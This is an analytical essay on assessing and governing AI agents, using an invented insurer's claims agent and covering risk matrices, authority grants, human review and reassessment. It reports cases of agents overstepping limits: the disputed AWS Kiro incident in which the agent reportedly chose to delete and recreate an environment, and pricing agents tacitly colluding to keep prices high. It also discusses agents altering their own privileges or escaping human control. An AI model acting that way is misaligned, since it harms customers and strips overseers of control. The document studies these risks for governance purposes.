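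A second model needs a separate test on the insurer's own claims. Suppose the main model is wrong on 1% of claims and the second on 2%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.02%. If the second model repeats half of the main model's errors, both are wrong on 0.5%, which is 25 times as many. The same problem arises when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared errors as correct. People therefore need to check a sample of the claims on which the models agree.

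A company with a pricing agent can run it in a simulated market against copies of itself and other kinds of agent, then compare the resulting prices with the competitive level. The company can also test whether the agent needs to see rivals' prices. Reading the agent's instructions would be a poor substitute for these tests, because agents told only to seek profit kept prices high in one setup and competed in another.

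### What needs a regulator or shared data

A regulator can find out how many competing firms use the same model and make them all pause at once, which no deployer can do. European financial firms already have to give authorities a register of their technology suppliers, and in November 2025 European regulators used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical. A regulator could also run an exercise in which many firms lose access to the same model on the same day. Employers' audits of hiring tools have a similar limit, because each covers one employer and cannot show that the same people are rejected everywhere.

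Shared incident data would help with errors that look minor to each firm. If 40 insurers each notice three strange refusals a week, none may investigate, but 120 similar reports in one database would suggest a common cause. Mohanty (2026), in a working paper also called *Governing AI Agents*, recommends incident reporting because failures can cascade from individuals to businesses and then to society. Kim and colleagues suggest that public leaderboards should track correlations between models as well as individual scores, which would require no new tests.

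Incident reports are less useful against tacit collusion, because nothing malfunctions and customers cannot see what the competitive price would have been. A competition authority would need price and cost data from all the sellers in a market, along with details of the information their agents could access.

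## Combining different harms in one decision

The harms an agent can do come in different units, including dollars, injuries, disclosures and gaps between groups. The insurer still needs one answer about what its claims agent may do, and a single score looks like the obvious way to get it. The argument runs:

1. Deciding requires comparing the options.
2. Comparing the options requires a common scale for their harms.
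3. Therefore, an organization that has to decide must put all the harms on one scale.

### Whether a decision needs one scale

The first premise has an exception, because the insurer can rule out an option without comparing it with another. For example, it can reject any agent that sends diagnoses to employers without putting a value on the harm of disclosure. But several options may remain, including leaving the claims to clerks, and the insurer then has to compare them.

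The second premise is too strong, because some comparisons don't require a common scale. If one agent pays more accurately than another, leaks less information and delays fewer operations, it does less harm on any scale. People can also tell that a preventable death is worse than a late letter without converting both to the same unit. A common scale matters when one option causes less of one serious harm but more of another.

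Even then, a precise scale may not exist. Suppose the insurer cannot say whether 400 improper disclosures a year are worse than ten delayed operations. If the two were equally bad, 399 disclosures would be less bad than the ten delays, yet most people would be just as unsure about 399. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used cases like this to argue that sometimes neither option is better, but the two are not equally good either.

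A defender of the single scale can answer that choices already imply dollar values for harms. An insurer that refuses to spend $50,000 on a check that would prevent one delayed operation has valued preventing the delay at less than $50,000, whether or not anyone wrote the figure down. Writing the figure down can also prevent waste. If one department spends $200,000 to prevent a delayed operation while another turns down a check that would prevent one for $20,000, spending the $200,000 on such checks instead would prevent ten delays rather than one.

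This is a good reason to make trade-offs explicit, but it doesn't establish that one formula can cover every harm. Past choices imply prices only for the trades the insurer has faced, and usually only as a range. The insurer may also give one harm strict priority, so that it considers money only when two options treat patients equally well. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no numerical score can represent such a priority if both quantities vary continuously.

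### Four formulas

Published scores for agents mostly combine features that make harm more likely or more severe, such as autonomy and access to data. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve such features. It is unrelated to GovTech's framework with the same initials. The table compares TrustX ARC with the Degree of Autonomy score from Narayanan and Nagaraj, the AURA score from Satta Chiris and Mishra, and a score from Darapaneni and colleagues that multiplies four factors.

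| Method | Formula | What its creators applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| TrustX ARC | Average of 12 ratings, overridden by the highest rating | Seven illustrative types of agent |
| Degree of Autonomy | 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score | 17 simulated agents |
| AURA | 100 × weighted average of ratings from 0 to 1 | One sample case |
| Product | Probability of failure × exposure × action authority × propagation | None, as a conceptual model |

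None of the four publications reports a check against real incidents. A useful check would be to score many deployed agents in advance and then see whether those with high scores caused more harm. Scoring only agents that had already deleted a database would not be enough, because a formula that rated every agent as dangerous would pass that test.

In the Degree of Autonomy score, impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and the tool score up to 20. A total of 28.5 or more puts an agent in the top tier, and one below 15.2 puts it in the lowest. If the claims agent has an impact of 10 and full autonomy, it scores at least 0.6 × 10 × 5 = 30 and reaches the top tier whatever its tools. If a person must approve every action, autonomy falls to 1 and the agent scores at most 0.6 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the lowest tier. That drop is justified only if approval removes most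 of the danger, which is doubtful given how readily the résumé screeners followed biased advice.

Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool score and show that an agent cannot leave the lowest tier on its tool score alone. This does not prove, as they say it does, that having many tools can never by itself raise an agent's tier. For example, an agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3, like several in their inventory, scores 12.6 before its tools are counted. Thirteen read-only internal tools, at half a point each, would add 2.6 and move it into the middle tier.

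AURA's weighted score can stay low even when one danger is severe. As an example, Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to general dimensions, 40% to dimensions specific to the field and 10% to risks specific to the action. A danger in the last group could then add at most 10 points out of 100, and under their sample thresholds any action scoring below 30 is approved automatically. They also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread, which would alert a reviewer to a single severe rating, but the sample thresholds do not use that figure.

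Darapaneni and colleagues multiply the usual product of probability and impact by two more factors, authority and propagation. Propagation is the number of further steps a failure reaches before someone catches it. They argue that an organization can reduce harm without making the agent more accurate, by narrowing its authority or catching failures sooner. However, the formula can miss harm when authority is zero. They define action authority as what the system may change without a human, so an agent that only drafts refunds would have no authority and no expected harm, even if busy staff approved its wrong drafts.

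### Averages and worst scores

TrustX ARC illustrates the danger of averaging. Suppose an agent has a rating of 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on reversibility, because its actions cannot be undone:

average = (11 × 1 + 3) ÷ 12 ≈ 1.17

This average is well below 1.5, the framework's boundary between low and medium risk. A typical assistant that answers questions from documents has the same average, since Liu and colleagues give it ten ratings of 1 and two of 2.

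They avoid the problem with a "critical-dimension rule", under which any 3 makes the agent high risk. As published, the rules never let the average affect the rating, because a single 2 is enough for medium risk and an agent with only 1s always averages 1.

The rule has the opposite flaw, because it puts very different agents in the same tier. Twelve dimensions with three ratings each allow 531,441 combinations, of which one is low risk, 4,095 are medium and the other 99.2% are high. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the seven types that Liu and colleagues profile is rated low risk.

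The difficulty is clearest with agents that handle money. The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, so an agent that reorders printer paper should be in the same tier as one that trades millions of dollars of shares. In their worked example, Liu and colleagues place transaction agents in the medium tier, but only by giving them a 1 for action authority, which is the rating for agents that read or advise. A deployer who followed the rubric would get a different answer.

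A worst-score rule also doesn't reflect partial improvement. If an agent has three 3s and its deployer eliminates two of them, the agent stays in the high tier. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find the rule too restrictive, and mention voice technology in Britain's National Health Service as a useful product with high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early warnings help developers add safeguards. These are good reasons to examine every agent with a 3, but not to treat all such agents alike after that examination.

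### Risk matrices and their critics

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as low or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes under 10%. They can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

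Suppose the insurer's matrix treats an annual probability of 50% or more as high and a loss of $500,000 or more as high. A risk is low if its probability and loss are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

| Fault | Probability in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payments | 45% | $450,000 | $202,500 | Low |
| Wrong reminder letters | 90% | $100,000 | $90,000 | Medium |

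The insurer would fix the letters first, although the duplicate payments cost more than twice as much on average. The matrix leads to this mistake even though it meets Cox's minimum standard, weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one (Eight to Late, *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, 2009). The matrix meets that standard because high risks cost at least $250,000 on average and low risks cost less, but a medium risk can still be smaller than a low one.

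Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe events are rare and mild ones common. In a version of his example, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75, and count as high at 0.5 or above. A risk is rated low if neither value is high and medium if one is. The product of likelihood and severity is then above 0.125 for every low risk and at most 0.125 for every medium risk. Someone who used the matrix to choose the larger of a low and a medium risk would be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

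Severe events are often rarer because organizations work hardest to prevent them. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for wrong rankings in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were rarer (a correlation of −0.81). The matrix still correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones, though the low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. The researchers found wrong rankings only after adding invented infections that fitted the trend. Cox's worst case is therefore possible with realistic data, but this study doesn't show that it is frequent.

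Another weakness matters more for agents because they repeat small actions very often. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. A repeated one-ounce leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, yet ranks below a single leak of 10 pounds. An insurer could make the same error if it rates the severity of each wrong payment without multiplying by 200,000 claims.

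If a risk must reach a minimum score for both impact and likelihood, falling short on one can exclude it altogether. For the research agent from Khoo and colleagues, the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A catastrophic risk that scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood would therefore need no safeguards, while a moderate risk that scored 3 and 4 would need them.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices as a way to prompt discussion, keep workshops on track and draw attention to the highest priorities. He also objects that critics judge poorly defined matrices apart from the information people put into them. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices as one input to a decision, provided that the matrix alone doesn't settle it. Better design can also make the ratings more reliable. If each band covers values ten times as large as the last, and the rating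 is the sum of the two band numbers, a risk rated two points higher is always larger. A risk rated one point higher can still be smaller, but by less than a factor of ten.

The case for using risk matrices to communicate risk is weaker than their popularity suggests. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found that matrices were not always better than plain text. Wilkinson and David (2009) add in *Back to Basics* that a matrix can be used to rank risks against one another but not to determine whether a single risk is tolerable.

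A matrix that covers several kinds of harm also implicitly sets exchange rates between them. If "severity 4" means a loss of $1 million on the financial scale and one permanent disability on the safety scale, the insurer has valued a disability at $1 million. Vatanpour and colleagues quote guidance from Britain's health service that a matrix should cover clinical, financial and reputational risks, and an international standard's warning that different kinds of consequence are difficult to combine or compare. Someone should choose these equivalences openly, because the ratings depend on them.

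### Weighing harms and setting limits

In a cost-benefit analysis, the insurer would assign a value to every harm and use the agent if the benefits exceeded the total. Critics hold that no benefit can justify certain harms, even if every harm is valued accurately.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating AI's harms as risks is a choice, and that risk regulation copes badly with harms nobody can quantify and gives the public few ways to take part. Europe's data-protection regulators made a related objection in 2014. They accepted that a company whose data processing was low-risk could do less paperwork, but insisted that it must respect people's rights whatever the level of risk.

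Critics worry that adding up benefits and harms can let many small gains outweigh one person's life. If an agent saved each of an insurer's 200,000 members $60 a year, the total would be $12 million. If it also caused one death a year, which the insurer valued at $10 million, the benefits would exceed the harm, even though no member would have gained anything comparable to what the person who died lost.

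Supporters of weighing can reply that societies make such trades constantly, for example when they build roads or decide how many ambulances to buy. A ban on any risk of death would also rule out human clerks, since they make mistakes. Limits can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. If the insurer stopped using the agent and took three weeks instead of a day to approve operations, some patients would get worse while they waited.

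The critics' best answer is that limits can allow some risk. The insurer can promise not to use race as a reason for refusal and to let everyone contest a decision, even though it cannot promise that no patient will die because of an error. In addition, road users share the risks and benefits of roads, whereas wheelchair users suffer half of the claims agent's errors and receive no more of the savings than anyone else.

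Limits have problems too. A 1% limit allows a risk of 0.99% but not one of 1.01%, although the two are almost the same. Limits can also conflict, as when a company needs data on race to test for discrimination but has promised not to collect it. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights combines limits with weighing. It requires any restriction on a right to respect the essence of that right, which is a limit, and to be proportionate, which involves weighing.

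Weighing harms against each other is better than setting limits for deciding how much to spend on preventing accidental errors, because money spent on one precaution is unavailable for another. Weighing is a bad method for deciding whether a group may bear much more than its share of the harm, because the total is the same whoever bears it. An assessor can use both methods by checking the limits first and weighing only the options that meet them.

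### The claims agent in full

The full assessment of the claims agent uses the invented figures from earlier sections and a few new ones. Suppose half of the agent's 200 errors a year are wrongful refusals, and one wrongful refusal in 500 leads to a death. That death rate could be ten times too high or too low. The insurer covers 100,000 patients, of whom 2,000 use wheelchairs.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Reversibility | Who bears it | How sure the estimate is |
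|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 10 disputes a year | $10,000 each in costs, or far more in a group action | Low; costs are rarely recoverable | Insurer | Unsure, as the law is unsettled |
| Financial | 200 errors a year; a faulty update once in 10 years | $800 per error; $493,000 per update | Partial | Insurer and patients | Good for errors, weak for updates |
| Safety | 100 wrongful refusals and 0.2 deaths a year | Injury or death | None | Patients | Very unsure |
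| Privacy | 400 improper disclosures a year | From embarrassment to danger | None once someone has read the letter | Patients | Fair for the number, poor for the effects |
| Civil-rights | 2.5% of wheelchair users' claims, 0.05% of others' | Unequal access to treatment | Partial | Wheelchair users | Good for this group; others untested |
| Reputational | Once in 10 years, after a faulty update | 160 members leave, costing $240,000 | Partial | Insurer | Weak |
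| Systemic | 1% a year for a week's outage of a shared model | $1 million for this insurer's patients; up to $10 billion if 50 insurers stop | Partial | Patients of every insurer | The insurer cannot estimate it alone |

The insurer sets three limits before it considers any savings:

- **Safety:** errors may not expose any group of patients to an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000, the British tolerability limit for the public.
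- **Civil rights:** the agent may not make final refusals for a group it wrongly refuses more than twice as often as other patients.
- **Privacy:** letters with health details may go only to the patient.

The agent clearly fails the civil-rights limit, since it errs 49 times as often on wheelchair users' claims, assuming that refusals make up half the errors in both groups. It also fails the privacy limit. Whether it meets the safety limit depends on how the insurer handles uncertainty. The insurer's best estimate is 0.1 deaths a year among 2,000 wheelchair users, or 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. If refusals are ten times as dangerous as the insurer thinks, the risk is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. The insurer should use the higher figure, because patients would be harmed if its best estimate were too low. Averaged over all patients, even the higher risk is only 1 in 50,000,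 so checking only the average would have missed the problem.

The agent as designed is therefore unacceptable, however much it saves. Suppose instead that the insurer lets it approve claims but not refuse them. The agent pays 170,000 claims a year and refers the other 30,000 to five clerks, who each decide 30 a day for 200 days and cost $100,000 a year. The clerks prevent 80 of the 100 wrongful refusals the agent would have made. The next table uses values of $10 million for a death and $500 for a disclosure, and omits systemic harm, which is the same for both versions.

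| Yearly amount | Agent may refuse | Agent may only approve |
|---|---|---|
| Staff costs saved | $3,330,000 | $2,830,000 |
| Payment errors and faulty updates | −$209,000 | −$145,000 |
| Deaths | −$2,000,000 | −$400,000 |
| Disclosures | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Legal costs and lost members | −$124,000 | −$44,000 |
| Net benefit | $797,000 | $2,041,000 |

An insurer that skipped the limits and asked only whether the original agent's benefits exceeded its harms would have approved it. The approve-only version does better even on cost-benefit grounds, but that result depends on the weakest estimate in the assessment. If fewer than about one wrongful refusal in 2,250 led to a death, the original would come out ahead, and the insurer's range runs from one in 5,000 to one in 50. (Both columns also assume that clerks doing all the work would cause no harm, so a real assessment should measure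 their errors too.)

TrustX ARC would not distinguish between the two versions. Both execute payments and read regulated medical data, so both score 3 on at least two dimensions, although one causes a fifth as many deaths as the other.

The approve-only agent meets the civil-rights limit because it makes no final refusals. It only just meets the safety limit, because with 20 wrongful refusals left, half of them affecting wheelchair users, the higher estimate equals the limit of 1 in 10,000. The insurer must therefore check that clerks correct 80% of wrongful refusals. The agent still fails the privacy limit, since an approval letter can disclose as much as a refusal. The insurer has to restrict who receives the letters before it uses either version.

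A cheaper alternative would be to let the agent refuse anyone except wheelchair users. That would address the disparity the insurer has found, but the insurer has not tested other groups, such as people with rare diseases, whose files may be just as unfamiliar to the agent.

The change could also replace one form of unequal treatment with another. The agent will refer wheelchair users' valid claims to clerks more often, so these claimants will wait longer. If clerks correct the same share of errors in both groups, the remaining wrongful refusals will still fall on wheelchair users 49 times as often. Clerks will also know that the agent approved none of the files they receive, which could bias them towards refusal. The insurer can reduce that bias by also sending them some claims the agent would have approved, and it should compare the clerks' error rates for the two groups.

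"Approve" has to mean paying a valid claim in full and on time. An agent that pays $200 of a $2,000 claim has refused $1,800, and one that leaves a claim pending for two months may have in effect refused the treatment.

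## Setting and revising an agent's authority

The approve-only claims agent did better in the assessment, but "may approve claims" is too vague for software to enforce. The insurer has to turn that phrase into a grant of authority that states what the agent may do alone, how much it may spend, what needs a person's approval and what it may not do at all.

| Part of the grant | Terms for the claims agent | Reason |
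|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Pay a valid claim in full and write to the patient about it | Wrongful refusals do far more harm than wrong payments |
| Spending and volume limits | $2,000 for each course of treatment and $250,000 a day in total | The agent could split a large payment, and a faulty update could overpay every claim |
| Actions that need approval | Any payment above $2,000 | Each error costs more |
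| Withheld actions | Refusing a claim, paying only part of it or holding it for more than a day; sending health details to anyone but the patient; changing its own permissions | The agent failed the civil-rights and privacy limits |

The insurer bases the daily limit on its estimate of the tail loss. Suppose the agent pays 466 claims a day, averaging $400 each, or about $186,000 in total. If a faulty update added $300 to every payment, the $250,000 limit would stop the agent after about 357 claims and $107,000 in overpayments. Without the limit, three days of the fault would cost $419,000. A limit of $190,000 would reduce the loss to about $81,000, but the agent would also reach it on ordinary busy days, and patients would wait for their money. A fault that added only $100 would bring the daily total to $233,000 and never reach the $250,000 limit, so the insurer also needs an alarm on the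 average payment.

An agent's authority can also expire. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human-resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. IMDA recommends such time limits in general and advises that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

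### Five roles for the user

The insurer must also decide how closely to involve its clerks. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role of the user, meaning whoever gives the agent its task.

| User's role | Division of work | Example with a claims clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The clerk decides the claim and asks the agent to find a policy clause |
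| Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent checks the policy while the clerk reads the medical file |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can redirect it but not take over | The agent asks the clerk how to interpret an unusual diagnosis, then decides |
| Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The clerk approves a $4,500 payment |
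| Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else | The agent pays claims while the clerk watches |

The roles cover much the same range as ExxonMobil's levels of allowed autonomy. Feng and colleagues assign one level to a whole agent, but a deployer can choose a role for each action. In the insurer's grant, clerks are observers for payments up to $2,000, approvers for larger ones and operators for refusals. This fits the advice of Feng and colleagues that the operator role suits high-stakes expert work and the approver role suits large numbers of minor decisions.

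In this scheme the user can be another AI agent, so an "approved by user" log entry does not prove that a person saw the request. The patient has none of the five roles and can influence the decision only by complaining or appealing.

### The three tiers at Dayos

Dayos, a business-software company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its own internal IT requests, known as tickets. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions:

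- How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Can someone undo the action?
- Could a person realistically review each step?

The scores placed each type in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | The agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | It proposes a solution and acts once the employee who asked confirms it; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
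| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | It diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | None |

Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in license fees. The account in IMDA's framework is the company's own and includes no error rates, audit results or rule for combining the three scores. It shows how a company can turn an assessment into permissions, but not how often the agent makes mistakes.

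The first tier also looks less safe than Dayos claims. Dayos considers every action in it reversible, but if the agent gives someone access to a confidential folder, revoking the access will not erase what that person has read. The employee's confirmation is no protection if the person asking for a password reset is an impostor. Dayos should therefore verify the requester's identity separately and put access to sensitive files in a higher tier.

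The tiers also depend on the agent sorting tickets correctly. People set the tier for each type of ticket, but the agent reads the tickets and judges their urgency and complexity. If it mistook a security change for a routine access request, it might act without an engineer's approval. Dayos could prevent this by giving the agent no credentials for third-tier actions, so that a sorting mistake would end in a failed request.

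### The advice of six security agencies

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommend giving agents less authority than many deployers will want. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task could be reduced or eliminated before automating it, since that may be safer.

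For organizations that go ahead, the agencies recommend:

- increasing access and autonomy in stages, and reducing them after failures
- having the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval
- requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action
- preventing agents from changing their own privileges
- making agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default

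A hypothetical procurement agent illustrates the danger of granting authority and never reviewing it. The organization gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then use the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record the actions of a trusted agent.

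A strict reading of this advice rules out even the approve-only claims agent, because medical files are sensitive. The agencies are not entirely consistent. They also recommend requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which an organization following the first rule would never delegate. Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes.

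The agencies advise organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, but they do not weigh the harm to patients who wait longer for a clerk's decision. Although their security guidance is not legally binding, an insurer that departs from it should record its reasons in case a patient sues.

### How well people review an agent's actions

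Many deployers rely on human approval to make a broad grant safe. Approval is less effective if reviewers have automation bias, a tendency to trust an automated system too much, as the résumé screeners did when they followed biased advice. Expertise reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

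Repeated requests cause a separate problem, approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Anthropic notes that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

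A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, a software site, reports the results of one that Anthropic ran:

| | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated classifier | 937 | 89% |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not fall. If the classifier and the testers made their mistakes independently, using both would still let through 9.5% of dangerous commands (0.11 × 0.864), compared with 11% for the classifier alone.

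Anthropic sells Claude Code and cites its own testing to justify making automated review the default on several plans. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files. A classifier could block every dangerous command by blocking everything, so a deployer also needs to know how many safe commands it blocks. Still, the low detection rate and its decline over a session are good reasons not to assume that a person will catch most of an agent's dangerous actions.

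### Approved steps and outcomes nobody approved

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful result one step at a time. For example, a coding agent might ask an engineer for permission to create a new customer database, then to connect the company's website to it, and then to delete the old database because nothing uses it. Each request is reasonable given the previous ones. But if the agent never copied the records to the new database, the engineer has approved every step of a process that erases them.

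Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that this gap between approved operations and their combined outcome is a general weakness of oversight. One of Huang's examples is an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to PC Gamer, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption when it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

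Amazon disputes this account. It blames an employee's error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions. According to The Decoder, the company told reporters that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

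The two accounts conflict less than Amazon suggests, since the agent may have chosen to delete the environment and the misconfigured role may have allowed it to. Outsiders cannot determine how much the agent contributed, because Amazon has a commercial interest in blaming the role and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

Neither account supports Huang's use of the case. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, but that users can change what it may do. One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention". If so, nobody approved the individual steps, and the failure was giving the agent too much authority. Huang's general point holds without this example, because the database case depends only on a reviewer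 seeing one request at a time.

### Review at points of consequence

Deployers can reduce fatigue and the problem of accumulating steps by having agents ask for approval less often and at better moments. IMDA recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to modify them. It can also ask again when a new command resembles one the user has already approved but looks riskier.

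At a checkpoint, the reviewer needs to see the results so far as well as the next command. Before deleting the old database, the agent's software could report that it holds 40,000 customer records and the new one holds none. The software should count the records itself, because the agent's own summary might repeat its mistake. Limits on totals also protect against accumulation, which is why the claims agent's $2,000 limit applies to a course of treatment and not to each payment.

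Fewer requests also leave more time for each. A clerk who reviewed only 20 claims in an eight-hour day would have 24 minutes for each, instead of less than one. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that users read plans more carefully than individual requests. That is plausible, but users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

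The deployer should then measure whether the review works. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how long they take, since few overrides or very quick approvals may be signs of rubber-stamping. But an override rate is hard to interpret alone. If reviewers never reject a correct proposal, then:

override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

A 4% override rate could mean that clerks catch every error by an agent that is wrong 4% of the time, or only a fifth of the errors by an agent that is wrong 20% of the time. The insurer can tell which is true by planting proposals it knows to be wrong. If clerks catch 60 of 100, the insurer should expect human review to stop about 60% of such errors. It should also repeat the test late in the day, when the clerks are tired.

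### Who accepts the residual risk

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organizations to define in their policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. Neither they nor IMDA specifies how senior these people should be.

A sensible rule is that whoever signs must be able to stop the deployment and must answer for any harm. The head of claims could accept the insurer's own losses from payment errors up to the department's budget, but the board should decide whether to accept a risk to patients' lives. For the approve-only agent, the board's document should state that the best estimate is 0.04 deaths a year, that the true figure could be from 0.004 to 0.4, and that patients bear this risk. The vendor and the team that built the agent should supply evidence but not sign, because they benefit from approval and would not bear the harm.

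The board's signature cannot make up for an agent's failure to meet a limit, such as the one that protects wheelchair users from unequal treatment. The acceptance should also have an end date and apply only to the agent the board assessed.

### When to reassess

An event that makes an assessment out of date should limit the agent's authority until someone repeats the assessment. Feng and colleagues propose a similar rule for autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's technical specifications or operating environment changed.

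| Event | What may no longer be true | Authority until the insurer has reassessed |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The error rates, and the evidence that the limits hold | The new model makes proposals on real claims, but the old one keeps deciding |
| New tool | The list of possible actions and of people they could affect | The agent cannot use the tool |
| New data source | The privacy assessment, and the estimate of how often attackers can reach the agent | The source stays disconnected |
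| New use | Most of the consequence assessment | The existing grant does not extend to it |
| Incident or near miss | The estimated likelihood of that failure | Staff take over the affected action |

IMDA adds declining performance and changes in legal requirements to the list of triggers. It would allow lighter reviews for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and require full reviews for a new model or more autonomy. Lighter paperwork is reasonable for minor changes, but the insurer should still rerun its tests after rewording the agent's instructions. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, many models did worse when only the wording of a request changed.

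Authority should be quicker to reduce than to increase. A fault can harm hundreds of patients in a day, while waiting another month to raise a limit only takes up some of the insurer's staff time. Before raising the payment limit from $2,000 to $5,000, the insurer needs evidence from claims of that size, because thousands of correct decisions on small claims reveal little about larger ones. If clerks review 300 of the larger claims and find no serious error in the agent's original proposals, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer would need 3,000 such claims with no serious error.

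GovTech Singapore expanded its use of coding agents in stages. From October 2025, it gave them only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that period, it built central monitoring and tested controls on such connections before extending the agents to developers in other agencies.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

All these methods assume that the deployer can keep some control over its agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build agents over which people would have none:

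1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. A fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond set constraints, so it could override human control.
3. The harms that could follow include deaths.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit.
5. Therefore, developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

Giving up control increases risk in many cases, but not all. Feng and colleagues note that a user's intervention can make the result worse, for example when the information is too complex for the user to understand. Anthropic's test suggests a second exception, since an automated check stopped a far larger number of dangerous commands than people did. A payment agent with a fixed $2,000 limit and no approvals may therefore be safer than one with no limit that relies on approval from a clerk who has already handled dozens of its requests that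 morning.

Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People prevented a disaster by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is good evidence for human control when people have independent information, but a tired clerk who sees only the agent's own summary is much less able to catch an error.

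The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit can also be disputed. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that others expect fully autonomous systems to compensate for human error or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that even a system as capable as a person should remain under some human control. This reply is persuasive if a system with limits could deliver most of the same benefits, but nobody has shown whether it could.

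The defense of bounded autonomy does not refute their conclusion, because an agent with enforced limits is not fully autonomous by their main definition. The fixed limit on the payment agent is a form of human control. But their definition shifts. In a table of autonomy levels, they count any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include ordinary coding assistants working in a sealed test environment. Their argument is much stronger against agents that can exceed their constraints than against all agents that write code.

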